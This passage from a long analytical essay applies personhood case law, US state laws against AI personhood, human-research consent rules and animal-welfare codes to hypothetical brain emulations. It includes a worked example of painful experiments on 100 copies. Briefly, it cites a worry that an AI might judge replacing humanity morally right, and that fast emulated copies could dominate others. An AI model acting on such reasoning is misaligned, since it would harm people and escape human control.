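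The Inter-American Court faced a similar question in *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica* (2012). Costa Rica's constitutional court had struck down the rules permitting in vitro fertilisation because the procedure leads to the loss of embryos. Article 4(1) of the American Convention protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The Inter-American judges applied each of the Vienna methods to this article. After hearing medical evidence, they concluded that conception happens when an embryo implants in the womb, because an embryo that never implants has no chance of developing. They read "in general" to allow protection to increase as the embryo develops, and held that an embryo was not a person under the article. Costa Rica had therefore violated the rights of the couples it had prevented from having children.

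An emulation's stored state is more like a frozen embryo than like a running emulation. It feels nothing, and it will never think unless somebody supplies a machine to run it. On the reasoning in *Artavia Murillo*, a court might give a stored state some protection and reserve full personhood for running emulations. The comparison is imperfect because an embryo has no past, while a stored state contains the plans, debts and friendships of someone who expects to wake up.

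The competing interests were stronger in the two embryo cases than in the bookkeeper's, which should help her. Any right for an embryo comes partly at the expense of the woman who carries it, or of people who want children, and the judges were reluctant to harm people to protect an embryo that might not be a person. In the bookkeeper's case, the competing interest is mostly her host's money.

Applying *Vo* to software would also be awkward, because each state could decide for itself whether an emulation is a person. The bookkeeper might be a person in Lisbon and equipment in another capital, and her host would choose where to run her accordingly. Legislatures do change who counts as a person, and Puerto Rico recently gave legal personality to zygotes, as Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) notes with disapproval.

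### Three ways around the question

A lawyer might avoid arguing about "human being" by claiming that the emulated person *is* the woman whose brain was scanned. That woman was born, nobody doubts that she was human, and on Bostrom and Shulman's view she has survived, so her rights would continue. But the scan destroyed her brain, which most legal systems treat as death, so her marriage has ended and her property has passed to her heirs.

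Copying makes the problem of identity worse. If two copies were each the same person as the original, they would have to be the same person as each other, yet one could be in prison while the other was on holiday. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, calls beings that can divide and merge at will "fission-fusion monsters", and thinks they would upset moral rules that assume separate individuals. A legislature could decide that only the first copy inherits the original's identity. That might be a sensible way to decide who inherits the original's flat, but it would be a terrible way to decide who is protected from torture, because the second copy feels pain just as the first does. Identity should determine what an emulated person inherits from her original, not whether anyone may hurt her.

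German law offers a limited fallback. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect a person's dignity does not end when she dies. If a host degraded an emulation of a dead woman, her family might invoke that duty against the host. But they would be protecting her memory, and any benefit to the emulation would be incidental.

States could also agree on a new treaty or protocol under which "human being" includes an emulated person. This would meet the objection about consent, but it would be slow. Shany observes that human rights treaties are hard to conclude and amend, and that campaigners sometimes avoid asking for new ones because the request seems to admit a gap in the existing ones. A campaign for a protocol could therefore weaken the argument that the Covenant already covers the bookkeeper. The protocol would also bind only the states that ratified it,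 so hosts could move to other states.

The remaining option is partial personhood. Legal personhood is the standing to hold rights or duties in law, and companies have had a version of it for centuries. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people?* contrasts this "thin" personhood, mainly the rights to own property, make contracts and go to court, with the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes the vote. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats all personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can take apart and reassemble for new kinds of entity. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for giving AI systems basic private-law rights as the foundation for any further regulation of them.

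An emulated person might not need a new law for this. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes an argument by the law professor Shawn Bayern that software could acquire legal powers by controlling a limited liability company. The software would make the decisions, and the company would own things and sign contracts. The bookkeeper could in principle run a company that owned her server and stored state, and set up further companies for her copies.

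Thin personhood would have greatly helped Jacoba in Berbice, who could complain to an official but could not sue. It would let an emulation own her server, so that no landlord could switch her off to make room for a better tenant, at least while she paid for the electricity. But company law doesn't address pain, because companies feel none, and it lets shareholders dissolve a company that is no longer useful. Treating personhood as a conferred bundle also gives up the idea in the Covenant's preamble that dignity is inherent. If a society confers personhood to solve a problem, it can withdraw it when the problem changes. Thin personhood would be a valuable addition to protection against torture and deletion, but if it replaced that protection, an emulation could own a bank account and still have no right to live.

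In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that the robots could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay opposing AI personhood, traces the longer dispute to which this episode belongs. The signatories rejected a status modelled on natural persons because it would give robots human rights, and one modelled on companies because a company always has humans behind it. The second objection is sound for a delivery robot, but it assumes the answer for an emulated person, because the question is whether she counts as a human behind the company she runs.

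Another objection is that courts need some way to punish a person who breaks the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes this point about current AI systems, which have no bodies to imprison and no feelings for a penalty to work on. But an emulated person is assumed to have feelings and can fear losing money or liberty as much as anyone, so if anything, the danger is that she would be too easy to punish.

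### Laws that deny personhood to machines

Domestic law often states what the treaties leave open. Under Germany's civil code, a human being's capacity to hold rights begins at the completion of birth. An American federal statute defines "person" and "human being" to include every infant member of *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. Congress was plainly not thinking of software, although the word "include" leaves room for others.

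Some American states now have laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Idaho passed the first in 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article on AI and embryos. Its law also excludes nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that adds land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases. The legislative history suggests that supporters in both states wanted to reserve personhood for *Homo sapiens* and believed that extending it further would dilute the rights of humans.

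Given what the legislators wanted, a court would probably apply these laws to an emulation. Her lawyer could argue that her intelligence is not artificial, because nobody designed it and it developed in a human childhood before a machine carried it on. The state would reply that she is software performing cognitive tasks on a computer, which is what most people mean by artificial intelligence, and that the computer is an inanimate object in any case.

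The bookkeeper's lawyer would do better to argue that she is the same legal person as her original. The Idaho statute forbids *granting* personhood, and if she is already that person, no court needs to grant her anything. Utah's statute is more carefully worded and bars government bodies from either granting or recognising personhood in the things it lists, so the argument would be much weaker there.

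Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Representative Cody Maynard filed House Bill 3546 in January 2026, and that legislators had passed or proposed similar measures in Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. His main worry was that companies would blame their software for accidents and escape liability. That worry is reasonable for a self-driving car, but addressing it in the bookkeeper's case doesn't require denying personhood. Employers are already liable for much of the harm their human employees do at work, even though those employees are legal persons.

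Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would class AI as non-sentient and bar it from owning land, intellectual property or bank accounts, the Russian news site Realnoe Vremya reported in *В Огайо предложили запретить признавать искусственный интеллект личностью*. Its sponsor also wants to keep AI from running companies, which would block Bayern's route. Declaring AI non-sentient by statute is worse than denying it personhood, because if the bill became law and a court applied it to emulations, an emulated person could not bring evidence that she was conscious. The legislature would already have decided that she was not.

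Campaigners want such rules adopted more widely. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, cited in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), calls for a ban on AI personhood. No state law can release the United States from the Covenant, since a country may not use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. But the United States ratified the Covenant on the understanding that its courts would not enforce it directly, so an Idaho judge would apply the Idaho statute.

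### The "rights monster" and whether it includes her

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, make the most developed recent case against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster* (2026). They argue that giving personhood to today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They consider both the natural personhood of biological humans and the "juristic" personhood of companies, the two routes by which the law now recognises persons. But in an accompanying summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel calls it inappropriate to rule out AI personhood merely because of what a system is made of.

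Their case against natural personhood starts from the view that human-like rights require consciousness. They think the way present neural networks are built makes them unlikely to be conscious. Hoel (2026) explains this kind of reasoning in a companion paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*. He treats a theory of consciousness as a rule that takes data about a system's internal workings and predicts what, if anything, the system experiences. A human brain supplies a great deal of such data, including its feedback loops, learning and changing activity, while Ned Block's enormous lookup table supplies almost none. The more a system resembles the brain rather than the lookup table, the more theories could count it as conscious and the greater its potential for consciousness.

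By that measure, an emulated person is about as far from the lookup table as software can get, because the emulation reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its behaviour. The architectural objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to her. It still has some force, because Hoel's example of a system close to the human brain is an alien brain also made of biological neurons, and an emulation would share a brain's organisation but not its cells. If the relevant data describe the chip's clock cycles and memory addresses, she is somewhat closer to ordinary computers. But if we assume that she is conscious, that assumption already answers the objection.

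Hoel and Aguirre add that even a conscious AI might have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like nature of leading systems makes this problem worse. A company can run many instances of one model at once, and it is hard to say which of them, if any, is the individual who would hold the rights. A single emulated person doesn't raise this difficulty, because she has one stream of experience and remembers one life. If a host started a thousand copies of her, the difficulty would return, most obviously at elections. That would be a good reason to limit copying, or to withhold votes from new copies until the law had settled how to count them, but not to let anyone torture the copies.

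They also raise the "utility monster", Robert Nozick's imagined being that gets so much out of life that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. In the companion paper, Hoel worries that an AI might see itself this way and conclude that replacing humanity was morally right. An emulation running at a hundred times normal speed might make a similar claim. Human rights law is a fairly good defence against that claim, because the bookkeeper's right to life would be equal to her neighbour's however fast she ran, and neither could justify the other's death by pointing to a larger total of happiness.

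Their warnings about losing control and about "machine corporations" apply much more directly to emulations. Copies of one talented trader, running fast and never retiring, could build up wealth and influence that no biological human could match, and their human outlook would not make them harmless. Bostrom and Shulman feared that a host would exploit such copies, but the copies, or whoever directs them, could also come to dominate everyone else. A legislature could address this danger with rules on copying, ownership and political power, without removing anyone's protection against being deleted or enslaved.

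Hoel and Aguirre recommend building AI that is not conscious, which would be dangerous if hosts applied the advice to emulations. Hoel's companion paper proposes ways of altering existing networks to bring them closer to the lookup table. For a customer-service model this may be sensible, and it could prevent a lot of suffering. If a host made the same kind of change to the bookkeeper, she might be gone even though her accounts still balanced and her letters home still sounded like her, and the host could then truthfully report that it employed nobody with any rights.

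They also recommend that natural persons keep control. A legislature that adopted this rule would have to say whether an emulated person could exercise that control or would be subject to it.

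## Research rules since 1947: human consent or the Three Rs for experiments on emulations

The Covenant bans experiments without free consent, but it does not cover how to ask for consent or what an experimenter may do after getting it. Doctors and governments have written separate codes for that, and scientists who experiment on animals follow different rules. Research rules would probably be the first to apply to an emulated person, because a laboratory is likely to run the first emulations and will want to test things on them.

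### Rules for people: ask first, and stop when asked

In August 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted sixteen defendants, most of them doctors, after a trial about experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for acceptable research on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must be legally able to consent, must be free of force, deceit and pressure, and must know the experiment's purpose, length and methods. Other conditions apply even when the subject consents. Researchers should already have results from animal experiments, and they should not start if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors running the experiment are also subjects. The subject may stop the experiment once she feels unable to go on.

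The World Medical Association, an international federation of doctors' organisations, adopted its own code, the *Declaration of Helsinki*, in 1964. The current version (2024) covers medical research on "human participants" and on identifiable human material or data. An independent committee must approve each study, and the search for knowledge can never take precedence over a participant's rights and interests. According to the association's slides on the *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024*, the revisers added that committees can suspend a study already under way and completely rewrote the paragraph on consent to storing and reusing people's data.

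In the United States, Congress set up a commission in 1974 to identify the principles behind such codes. Its Belmont Report of 1979 named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people who can deliberate decide for themselves, and to protect people who can't. The Belmont Report uses prisoners to show how these two requirements can conflict. Prisoners should be as free to volunteer as anyone else, but prison may pressure them into experiments they would refuse outside.

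The Common Rule, which US federal agencies apply to research they fund or carry out, turns these principles into a procedure. Under *Protection of Human Subjects* (eCFR, 2017), a researcher first sends her plan to an institutional review board. The board checks that she has minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. She then explains the study to each person and asks for consent. The consent form can't make participants give up their legal rights, and it must state that they may leave at any time without penalty. If the study causes unexpected serious harm, the board can stop it.

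### Rules for animals: use fewer and hurt them less

The zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch introduced the Three Rs in *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), asking scientists to replace, reduce and refine their experiments on animals. *Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* quotes the book's definition of *replacement*, which is using "insentient material" instead of conscious higher animals. *Reduction* means using fewer animals to get a given amount and precision of information, and *refinement* means making the remaining inhumane procedures rarer or less severe.

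The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) wrote the Three Rs into law. A scientist who wants to experiment on animals applies to a national authority, which checks whether she could do without them and plans to use as few as possible. The authority grades the severity of each procedure, then judges in a harm-benefit analysis whether the expected results justify the animals' suffering. An authorisation lasts five years at most. Inspectors visit at least a third of laboratories each year, sometimes without warning.

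Animals cannot consent to experiments, so the directive relies on fixed limits. Scientists may not cause severe suffering that is likely to last and cannot be relieved, and they may not experiment on great apes. But a government can seek an exception to either ban, for instance to use apes during an outbreak of a life-threatening disease.

American boards that review human research also weigh risks against the knowledge a study may yield, so the two systems differ less than they first seem to. But once a board approves a human study, the researcher must still ask people for their consent, while an approved animal study can begin.

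### How a computer model became an alternative to a subject

Russell and Burch considered using machines in place of laboratory animals. In 1955 Russell arranged for the cybernetician Ross Ashby to demonstrate a very simple device to Niko Tinbergen and his students of animal behaviour at Oxford. Ashby got it to produce, more or less on request, counterparts of many behaviours that the students were studying in animals. Russell and Burch concluded that such devices could answer preliminary questions that scientists would otherwise study using rats on electrified grids. They classed the devices as "absolute replacement", which requires no vertebrates at any stage. But they thought the electronics of their day could not match even the number of connections in a vertebrate brain.

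Laboratories still classify computer models this way. The University of British Columbia's guidance, *Replacement*, gives them as an example of "non-sentient systems". As far as anyone knows, no computer model that scientists now use in place of an animal is sentient, but an emulated person would be.

Russell and Burch's definition would rightly exclude her as a replacement, because a replacement has to be insentient. But the meaning has since shifted. Norecopa's *The Three Rs*, from a Norwegian centre for alternatives to animal experiments, notes that many people now take replacement to mean only the use of non-animal material. The European Union's directive follows the newer usage, requiring scientists to use a satisfactory method "not entailing the use of live animals" wherever possible. An emulated person is not a live animal, so the directive, read literally, could oblige a laboratory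 to try a new painkiller on her before trying it on a rat, the reverse of the order that the Nuremberg judges expected.

Better technology would make this problem worse, because a model that reproduces human pain more faithfully should better predict how patients will respond to a drug, but is also more likely to be sentient. Russell and Burch could ignore the problem because the machines they knew had, in their words, "negligible fidelity" to a whole nervous system.

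The university's list of replacements also includes studies on human volunteers, who are covered by the rules for human research instead of those for animals. Neither set of rules would cover an emulated person. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a "living individual". The directive covers live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods such as octopuses, so it excludes her both because she is not biologically alive and because she is human.

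Her original's status wouldn't help much either. CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that research involving only dead people isn't human subjects research under the Common Rule, and the stored state would be a record about a dead woman. The Declaration of Helsinki covers identifiable data, but it would protect her stored state only as it protects a medical file.

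American officials could close part of this gap quickly. The head of a federal agency may apply some or all of the Common Rule to research that the agency funds or regulates but the rule doesn't already cover, so an agency could require consent from emulations in that research without waiting for Congress. Anders Sandberg has proposed that researchers presume an emulation to have the same mental properties as its original. Extending the European directive to emulations would require new legislation, because the European Commission can update most of the directive's annexes by itself but not the article on which animals it covers.

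### One hundred copies, one hour of pain

Suppose a dying volunteer agrees to let a drug company scan her brain after her death. The company starts 100 copies of her from one stored state. It gives 50 a simulated painkiller and the other 50 nothing, puts all 100 through an hour of pain, and then deletes them. Suppose also that regulators have extended both the human consent rules and the Three Rs to emulations, so the company could be subject to either.

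A review board for human research might well approve the pain. Researchers already ask volunteers to hold a hand in ice water or to have chilli extract put on their skin, and a board would mainly want the pain to be bearable and each copy to be able to stop it. But it would reject the deletion if it regarded deleting a copy as killing her, because no board may approve a study in which the researchers kill the participants, even if they consent.

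An animal research authority would instead focus on the pain. It would treat the plan to delete the copies as routine, because a vet or another competent person decides at the end of a procedure whether to keep the animal alive. Under the directive's annex, *Severity Classification of Procedures*, short-term moderate pain makes a procedure "moderate", while inescapable electric shock is an example of a "severe" one. British Home Office guidance, which Norecopa's *Generation of pain* summarises, classes tests of acute pain as moderate if they last no more than three hours and the pain doesn't lead to distress. An hour of bearable pain would probably be moderate too, and an authority could approve it for a promising drug. The directive forbids experiments with serious injuries that may cause severe pain unless the animal has an anaesthetic, but this rule wouldn't apply because the company would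 produce the pain directly, without injuring the copies.

Deleting the copies could even count in the company's favour. Russell and Burch counted experiments on deeply anaesthetised animals that never wake up as replacement, because the animals feel no distress. The copies would be awake for their hour, but deleting them immediately afterwards would spare them lasting fear or bad memories, which someone who measured only suffering might regard as a refinement.

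#### How many copies

Neither system sets a maximum, but both give reasons to use far fewer than 100. The copies share one woman's brain and history, so they reveal little about how other patients would respond. Suppose the drug's true effect varies between people with variance *B*, and its measured effect varies between repeated tests on the same person with variance *W*. The company tests *m* pairs of copies of one volunteer, giving the drug to one copy in each pair. Its average result then estimates the effect on patients in general with variance *B* + *W*/*m*. Extra copies reduce only *W*/*m*. If the software runs identically every time, *W* is zero and the company learns nothing new from a second pair.

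The reduction rule would therefore require the company to cut the number sharply. A review board could require the same, because researchers must use a sound design that doesn't expose people to unnecessary risk. One weakness of the animal rules is that they grade severity by what a single animal is likely to experience. A hundred copies in moderate pain would get the same grade as two, and the total would matter only in the harm-benefit analysis.

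#### Whose consent, and how free it is

The company needs only the authority's permission under the animal rules, but under the human rules it needs consent from each copy, since each feels her own hour of pain.

That consent would mean little if a copy expected the company to delete her for refusing. Prisoners are in a similarly dependent position, and the same regulation (eCFR) has rules for research on them. The review board must check that the rewards aren't so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that a prisoner can no longer weigh the risks properly. Parole boards must ignore whether a prisoner took part, and at least one member of the review board must be a prisoner or a prisoner's representative. Equivalent rules for the copies would guarantee that taking part doesn't affect how long the company runs them, and would put an emulation on the review board.

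The prisoner rules would also block this study. They limit research to a few categories, mainly studies of crime and prisons, of conditions that especially affect prisoners, and of practices likely to improve the subject's health. The study doesn't fit the last category because the copies have no pain for the drug to relieve until the company causes it.

#### When thirty copies withdraw

Twenty minutes into the experiment, thirty copies say they want to stop. Under the Common Rule, the company must end their pain and may not penalise them. Unlike people who leave a drug trial, the copies can't go home, because they run on the company's hardware. Deleting them early would be an extreme penalty, so the company would have to keep hosting them, find them another host, or suspend those who agree to it. The consent form should, where appropriate, explain how participation will end in an orderly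 way, so the company should have budgeted for this before it started running any copies.

All 100 copies were the same woman twenty minutes earlier, so if thirty have withdrawn, the other seventy may be close to withdrawing too. Where appropriate, researchers must promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might change their minds about taking part. The company should tell the seventy about the withdrawals and ask again for their consent.

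The company should not start thirty replacements for copies that refuse. A restarted copy would not remember refusing, so the company could try different ways of asking until one agreed. No researcher has had this power over a human volunteer, so no consent rule mentions it. The board would need a record of every refusal, including those of copies that no longer exist.

Under the animal rules, a request to stop would be treated as a sign of distress. The severity annex's examples of moderate procedures include those that provoke attempts to escape something inescapable and are expected to cause moderate distress. Someone at the laboratory must stop *unnecessary* pain, but the experiment requires this pain, so the thirty emulations would probably have to continue. If one of them seemed likely to remain in moderate or severe distress after the hour ended, staff would have to kill her.

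#### Whether deletion needs its own consent

The company could argue that deletion is harmless as long as it keeps the stored state that all the copies started from. Each copy would lose one unpleasant hour, much as a sedated patient forgets a medical examination. Some copies would probably accept that and might even prefer it to living with the memory.

But the sedated patient wakes up, whereas a deleted copy continues only if a different copy can count as her. Philosophers disagree about that, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. A copy who agrees to an hour of pain hasn't thereby agreed that another copy's survival counts as her own. The company should therefore ask each copy separately about deletion, after the pain has stopped, and offer to suspend her instead, since storing a copy should cost much less than running her. If the company also plans to destroy the starting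 state, the comparison with sedation fails completely, because nobody would be left who had merely forgotten the experiment. That would be killing, and research rules don't let a participant consent to it.

### Can the original sign for her copies?

The company would much rather rely on the consent form the volunteer signed before she died. It has a fair practical argument, since a stored state can't answer questions and someone has to decide whether to start it. The volunteer knew her own tolerance for pain, and every copy will wake up remembering that she signed.

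That memory doesn't make the signature binding. If the copy is the same person as the original, she did consent, but research participants may withdraw consent at any time. If she is a different person, she never consented. Either way, the company has to stop when she objects, and it doesn't need to settle whether she is the same person first.

The company might respond by starting the copies already in pain, without asking them anything. The original's consent would then have to be enough. The obvious model is an advance directive, instructions someone writes for a time when she can't make decisions. But under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance decision takes effect only after the person has lost the capacity to decide, and she can use it only to refuse treatment. German legislators went further in 2016, when they voted to let adults agree in advance to certain drug research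 in case they later became unable to consent, for example because of dementia. Even that law depends on incapacity. A newly started copy can decide as well as her original could, so the company has no reason to consult an old document when it could ask her.

Parental consent is a closer match in one respect, because a parent gives permission for somebody else, but it would allow much less than the company needs. Under the American rules, researchers need the parents' permission and normally the agreement of any child capable of giving it, and a child's failure to object doesn't count as agreement. A study that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit is ordinarily allowed only if the risk is slightly above minimal and the research concerns the child's own disorder or condition. A study outside those limits needs a special federal review. The painkiller study would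 fail the ordinary test, since the copies have no condition it could help explain.

Parents also get this authority because they are expected to look after the child and can withdraw the child if the study goes badly. The original is dead and can do neither. If she signed because the company offered her family a large fee, the copies suffer for money they will never receive. They might still think it worthwhile, because they remember loving the same family, but the company can find that out only by asking them.

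The Common Rule also lets people give "broad consent" to unspecified future research on their stored information and specimens, for an indefinite period and without hearing about each study. This would be adequate if researchers only wanted to examine the wiring in a stored state. But broad consent covers only records, and a running copy is someone who can speak for herself. The company might still be tempted to rely on it, since a lawyer could describe the stored state as identifiable private information and treat the signature as permission for anything.

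The original's consent is best understood as permission to scan her brain, store the scan and start copies within limits she sets. If she has not agreed to copying, nobody should start a copy, even to see whether it feels differently. If she has agreed, the company could start one copy, in comfort, and describe the study to that copy. Identical copies will usually give the same answer to the same question, so the first copy's answer is good evidence of what the others would say. It is much poorer evidence of how they will feel forty minutes into the pain, so each copy needs a way to stop the pain herself.

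## Animal welfare codes since 1965: the Five Freedoms and the Five Domains

The Three Rs protect animals in laboratories, but farmers keep far more animals than scientists do. In the early 1960s, British law banned cruelty to farm animals but barely regulated how farmers housed them. Public concern grew after Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) attacked factory farming. The government then appointed a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell to investigate, and the committee's 1965 report began the modern series of welfare codes.

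### Room to turn round

The committee wanted every farm animal to have enough room to stand up, lie down, turn around, stretch its limbs and groom its whole body. This was a modest demand, since an animal could do all five in a pen not much longer than itself.

Brambell justified it by how much control farmers now had. In an intensive system, the farmer set the animal's space, diet, light, air and company from birth to slaughter. Brambell (1967), in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, quoted his committee's view that anyone who keeps a creature "wholly and continuously under control" must accept "total human responsibility" for it.

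Some farmers argued that an animal could not be suffering if it was growing fast or laying well. Brambell replied that active people who are forced to keep still often put on weight, and they don't take this as a sign of contentment. Others wanted scientific proof of suffering before anybody interfered with farming. Brambell called this "absolute nonsense", because nobody insists on measuring a child's suffering before helping. We judge other people's suffering by comparing it with our own, based on what they say and how they look and behave. He thought we should judge an animal's suffering the same way, though the animal can't tell us anything.

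Ministers accepted only part of the report. In a statement printed in Hansard (*HC Deb 05 August 1966*), they said they planned to advise that tethered cattle should "normally" be able to groom their flanks, rather than all parts of the body. In 1968 Parliament made it an offence to cause farm livestock unnecessary pain or distress, and ministers issued codes of recommendations under the same Act. Ignoring a code was not in itself an offence, but a prosecutor could use it as evidence against a farmer.

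### The Five Freedoms

In 1979 the government set up the Farm Animal Welfare Council to advise ministers. On 4 December the agriculture minister extended its remit to slaughterhouses, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 December 1979*. RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?* traces the Five Freedoms to a press statement that the Council issued the next day, prompted by John Webster, a professor of animal husbandry. Brambell's five demands had all concerned movement, but the new list also covered food, health and fear.

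In 1993 the Council added a "provision" to each freedom to tell keepers how to meet it. The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993) gives them in roughly these terms:

1. Freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition: fresh water within easy reach, and a diet that keeps the animal healthy and vigorous.
2. Freedom from discomfort: suitable surroundings, with shelter and a comfortable place to rest.
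3. Freedom from pain, injury or disease: prevention, or else quick diagnosis and treatment.
4. Freedom to express normal behaviour: enough space, proper facilities and the company of the animal's own kind.
5. Freedom from fear and distress: conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering.

A person can decline to use a human right, but four of the Council's Five Freedoms require the keeper to prevent something bad, such as hunger or pain. The other, the freedom to express normal behaviour, refers to what is normal for the species, regardless of what the individual animal might want.

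The Council described the freedoms as "ideal states rather than standards for acceptable welfare", but people have often read them differently. *Understanding the Five Domains Model of Animal Welfare*, a teaching text from the Jeanne Marchig International Centre for Animal Welfare Education in Edinburgh, calls them minimum requirements. On that reading, a farmer who doesn't fully provide them has done something wrong, rather than just fallen short of an ideal as everybody does.

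### How the Five Domains work

In 1994 David Mellor and Cam Reid proposed the Five Domains as a better way to predict how much an experiment would harm an animal. Assessors usually examined only the procedure, such as a series of injections, and overlooked the animal's other circumstances, such as living alone in a small cage. Mellor and Reid sorted the evidence under nutrition, environment, health and behaviour. Their fifth domain was the animal's mental state, which nobody can observe, so assessors must infer it from the other four. Since 1997 New Zealand's regulations have required animal ethics committees to use the model when they grade experiments.

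Mellor and his collaborators have revised the Five Domains model repeatedly. The first version named only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear and pain, and grouped every other bad experience under "distress". *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) explains that a longer list might have put off scientists who still doubted whether they should study animals' feelings. Later versions replaced "distress" with more specific experiences. Some of these, including breathlessness, nausea and about thirty kinds of pain, arise from a disturbance inside the body and drive the animal to correct it. Others, such as boredom, loneliness and frustration, depend on how the animal perceives its situation. The 2015 version added pleasant experiences. In 2020 the fourth domain became "behavioural interactions", with separate headings for the animal's interactions with its surroundings,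 with other animals and with people.

*Updating the Five Provisions* (Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor, 2026) divides the inference about an animal's mental state into two steps. The assessor first works out what an observation shows about the animal's body or its opportunities to act, and then names the experience that this probably causes. An empty trough means only that a cow may be thirsty. If the cow is searching for water and her skin is slow to flatten after a pinch, the assessor has much better evidence that the cow is thirsty now.

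The assessor grades bad experiences from A (none) to E (very severe) by their intensity and duration. Pleasant experiences have a separate scale of 0, +, ++ and +++. To award a plus, the assessor needs evidence that the animal has the chance to do something rewarding and takes it. Mellor and Reid rejected numerical scores from the start because they would make the grading look more precise than it can be. Mellor and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how to weigh one kind of experience against another, so an assessor can't combine the grades into a single measure of how good the animal's life is.

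### One horse, assessed twice

Mellor and colleagues mention stabled horses whose concentrated feed meets their nutritional needs but who cannot spend hours grazing, which horses are strongly motivated to do. Suppose one such mare lives alone in a clean, roomy stable, with fresh water, regular vet visits and an owner who handles her gently. She has started crib-biting, a repetitive habit in which a horse grips a fixed edge with its teeth.

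An inspector using the Five Freedoms would pass the mare on food and water, comfort and health, but fail her on normal behaviour because she has no grass and no other horse. He might hesitate over distress. The remedy is simple and obvious, but the Freedoms give him no way to grade how serious the failure is.

An assessor using the Five Domains would find nothing wrong with the mare's health or physical environment. Under nutrition, she would note that the diet is adequate but monotonous. Under behavioural interactions, she would record the lack of grazing and company, and cite the crib-biting as evidence that this affects the mare. She would then infer frustration, boredom and loneliness, and might grade them C because they are moderate but last most of the day. She should count the frustration only once, even though it concerns both food and behaviour. If the mare comes forward to be scratched,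 she might give the owner's gentle handling a +.

If the owner turned the mare out for six hours a day with a second horse, the inspector would probably pass her on everything, but the assessor would watch what the mare did in the field. If she grazed and the two horses groomed each other, the C might become a B and the + a ++. If the second horse chased her and she spent the afternoon beside the gate, the assessor would give no plus for the field and would have to add fear to the list.

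The second method gives a fuller picture, but it relies heavily on the assessor. Another assessor might reasonably have given the stable a D. The Farm Animal Welfare Council also noted that animals cope in different ways, and that one may show difficulty mainly in its behaviour while another has a larger change in heart rate or hormones. A quiet horse in the next stable might therefore be no happier than the crib-biter. Critics of the model have objected that its grades are subjective and that feelings are difficult to infer from behaviour. Littlewood and colleagues, who include the model's co-inventor, reply that assessors can largely deal with this by reporting their evidence and how confident they are. That would make poor inferences easier to spot, but careful assessors could still disagree.

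### Why the Freedoms were not enough

Mellor (2016) argues in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* that keepers can temporarily neutralise some bad experiences but can never eliminate them, because animals need them to survive. An animal that never felt thirsty, for example, would have little reason to drink. Complete freedom from hunger or fear is therefore impossible. Beausoleil, Swanson and colleagues (2023) note in *Application of the Five Domains model to food chain management* that most North American corporate welfare programmes use the Freedoms as their basic framework, so companies may have to prove that they have achieved something impossible.

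The criticism is somewhat unfair to the Council, which had said that the Freedoms were ideals. Its provision for thirst is ready access to fresh water, which any competent farmer can supply. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, defends the Freedoms as a memorable set of signposts to right action and thinks they complement the Domains. He is probably right for farm workers who have hundreds of animals to feed and little time.

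A more serious objection is that an animal could be free from hunger, pain and fear and still have nothing to enjoy. According to RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Domains of animal welfare?*, removing bad experiences leaves an animal in a neutral state at best. The Council partly recognised this in 1993, when it asked researchers to look for signs of good welfare as well as bad. It later introduced the idea of "a good life", which Littlewood and colleagues define as one in which positive experiences predominate.

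### Letting animals choose

Researchers can learn what an animal values by making it work for things. The Council's 1993 report describes pigs that had to press a plate more and more times for each reward. As the number of presses rose, they gave up the company of other pigs sooner than they gave up food. Other researchers measured how heavy a door a bird would push open to reach a mate. Hens about to lay an egg would do almost any amount of work for a nest.

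These experiments use choice to find out what else an animal needs, while more recent writers treat choosing as good for the animal in itself. Mellor's group uses the word "agency" for voluntary behaviour directed at the animal's own goals. Webster has replaced the freedom to behave normally with "freedom of choice", which he thinks shows more respect for autonomy. Littlewood and colleagues have similarly replaced "appropriate behaviour" with "appropriate choices" in the Five Provisions, a list of what keepers should supply that Mellor drew up in 2016 to go with the Domains. The options must lead to different results and be neither too easy nor too hard for the animal. It should also have some way of avoiding people or influencing how they treat it. Littlewood and colleagues cite a review in which most experiments found that animals did better when they had a choice, although the experiments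 were few and covered a narrow range of species.

### Who decides, and who can object

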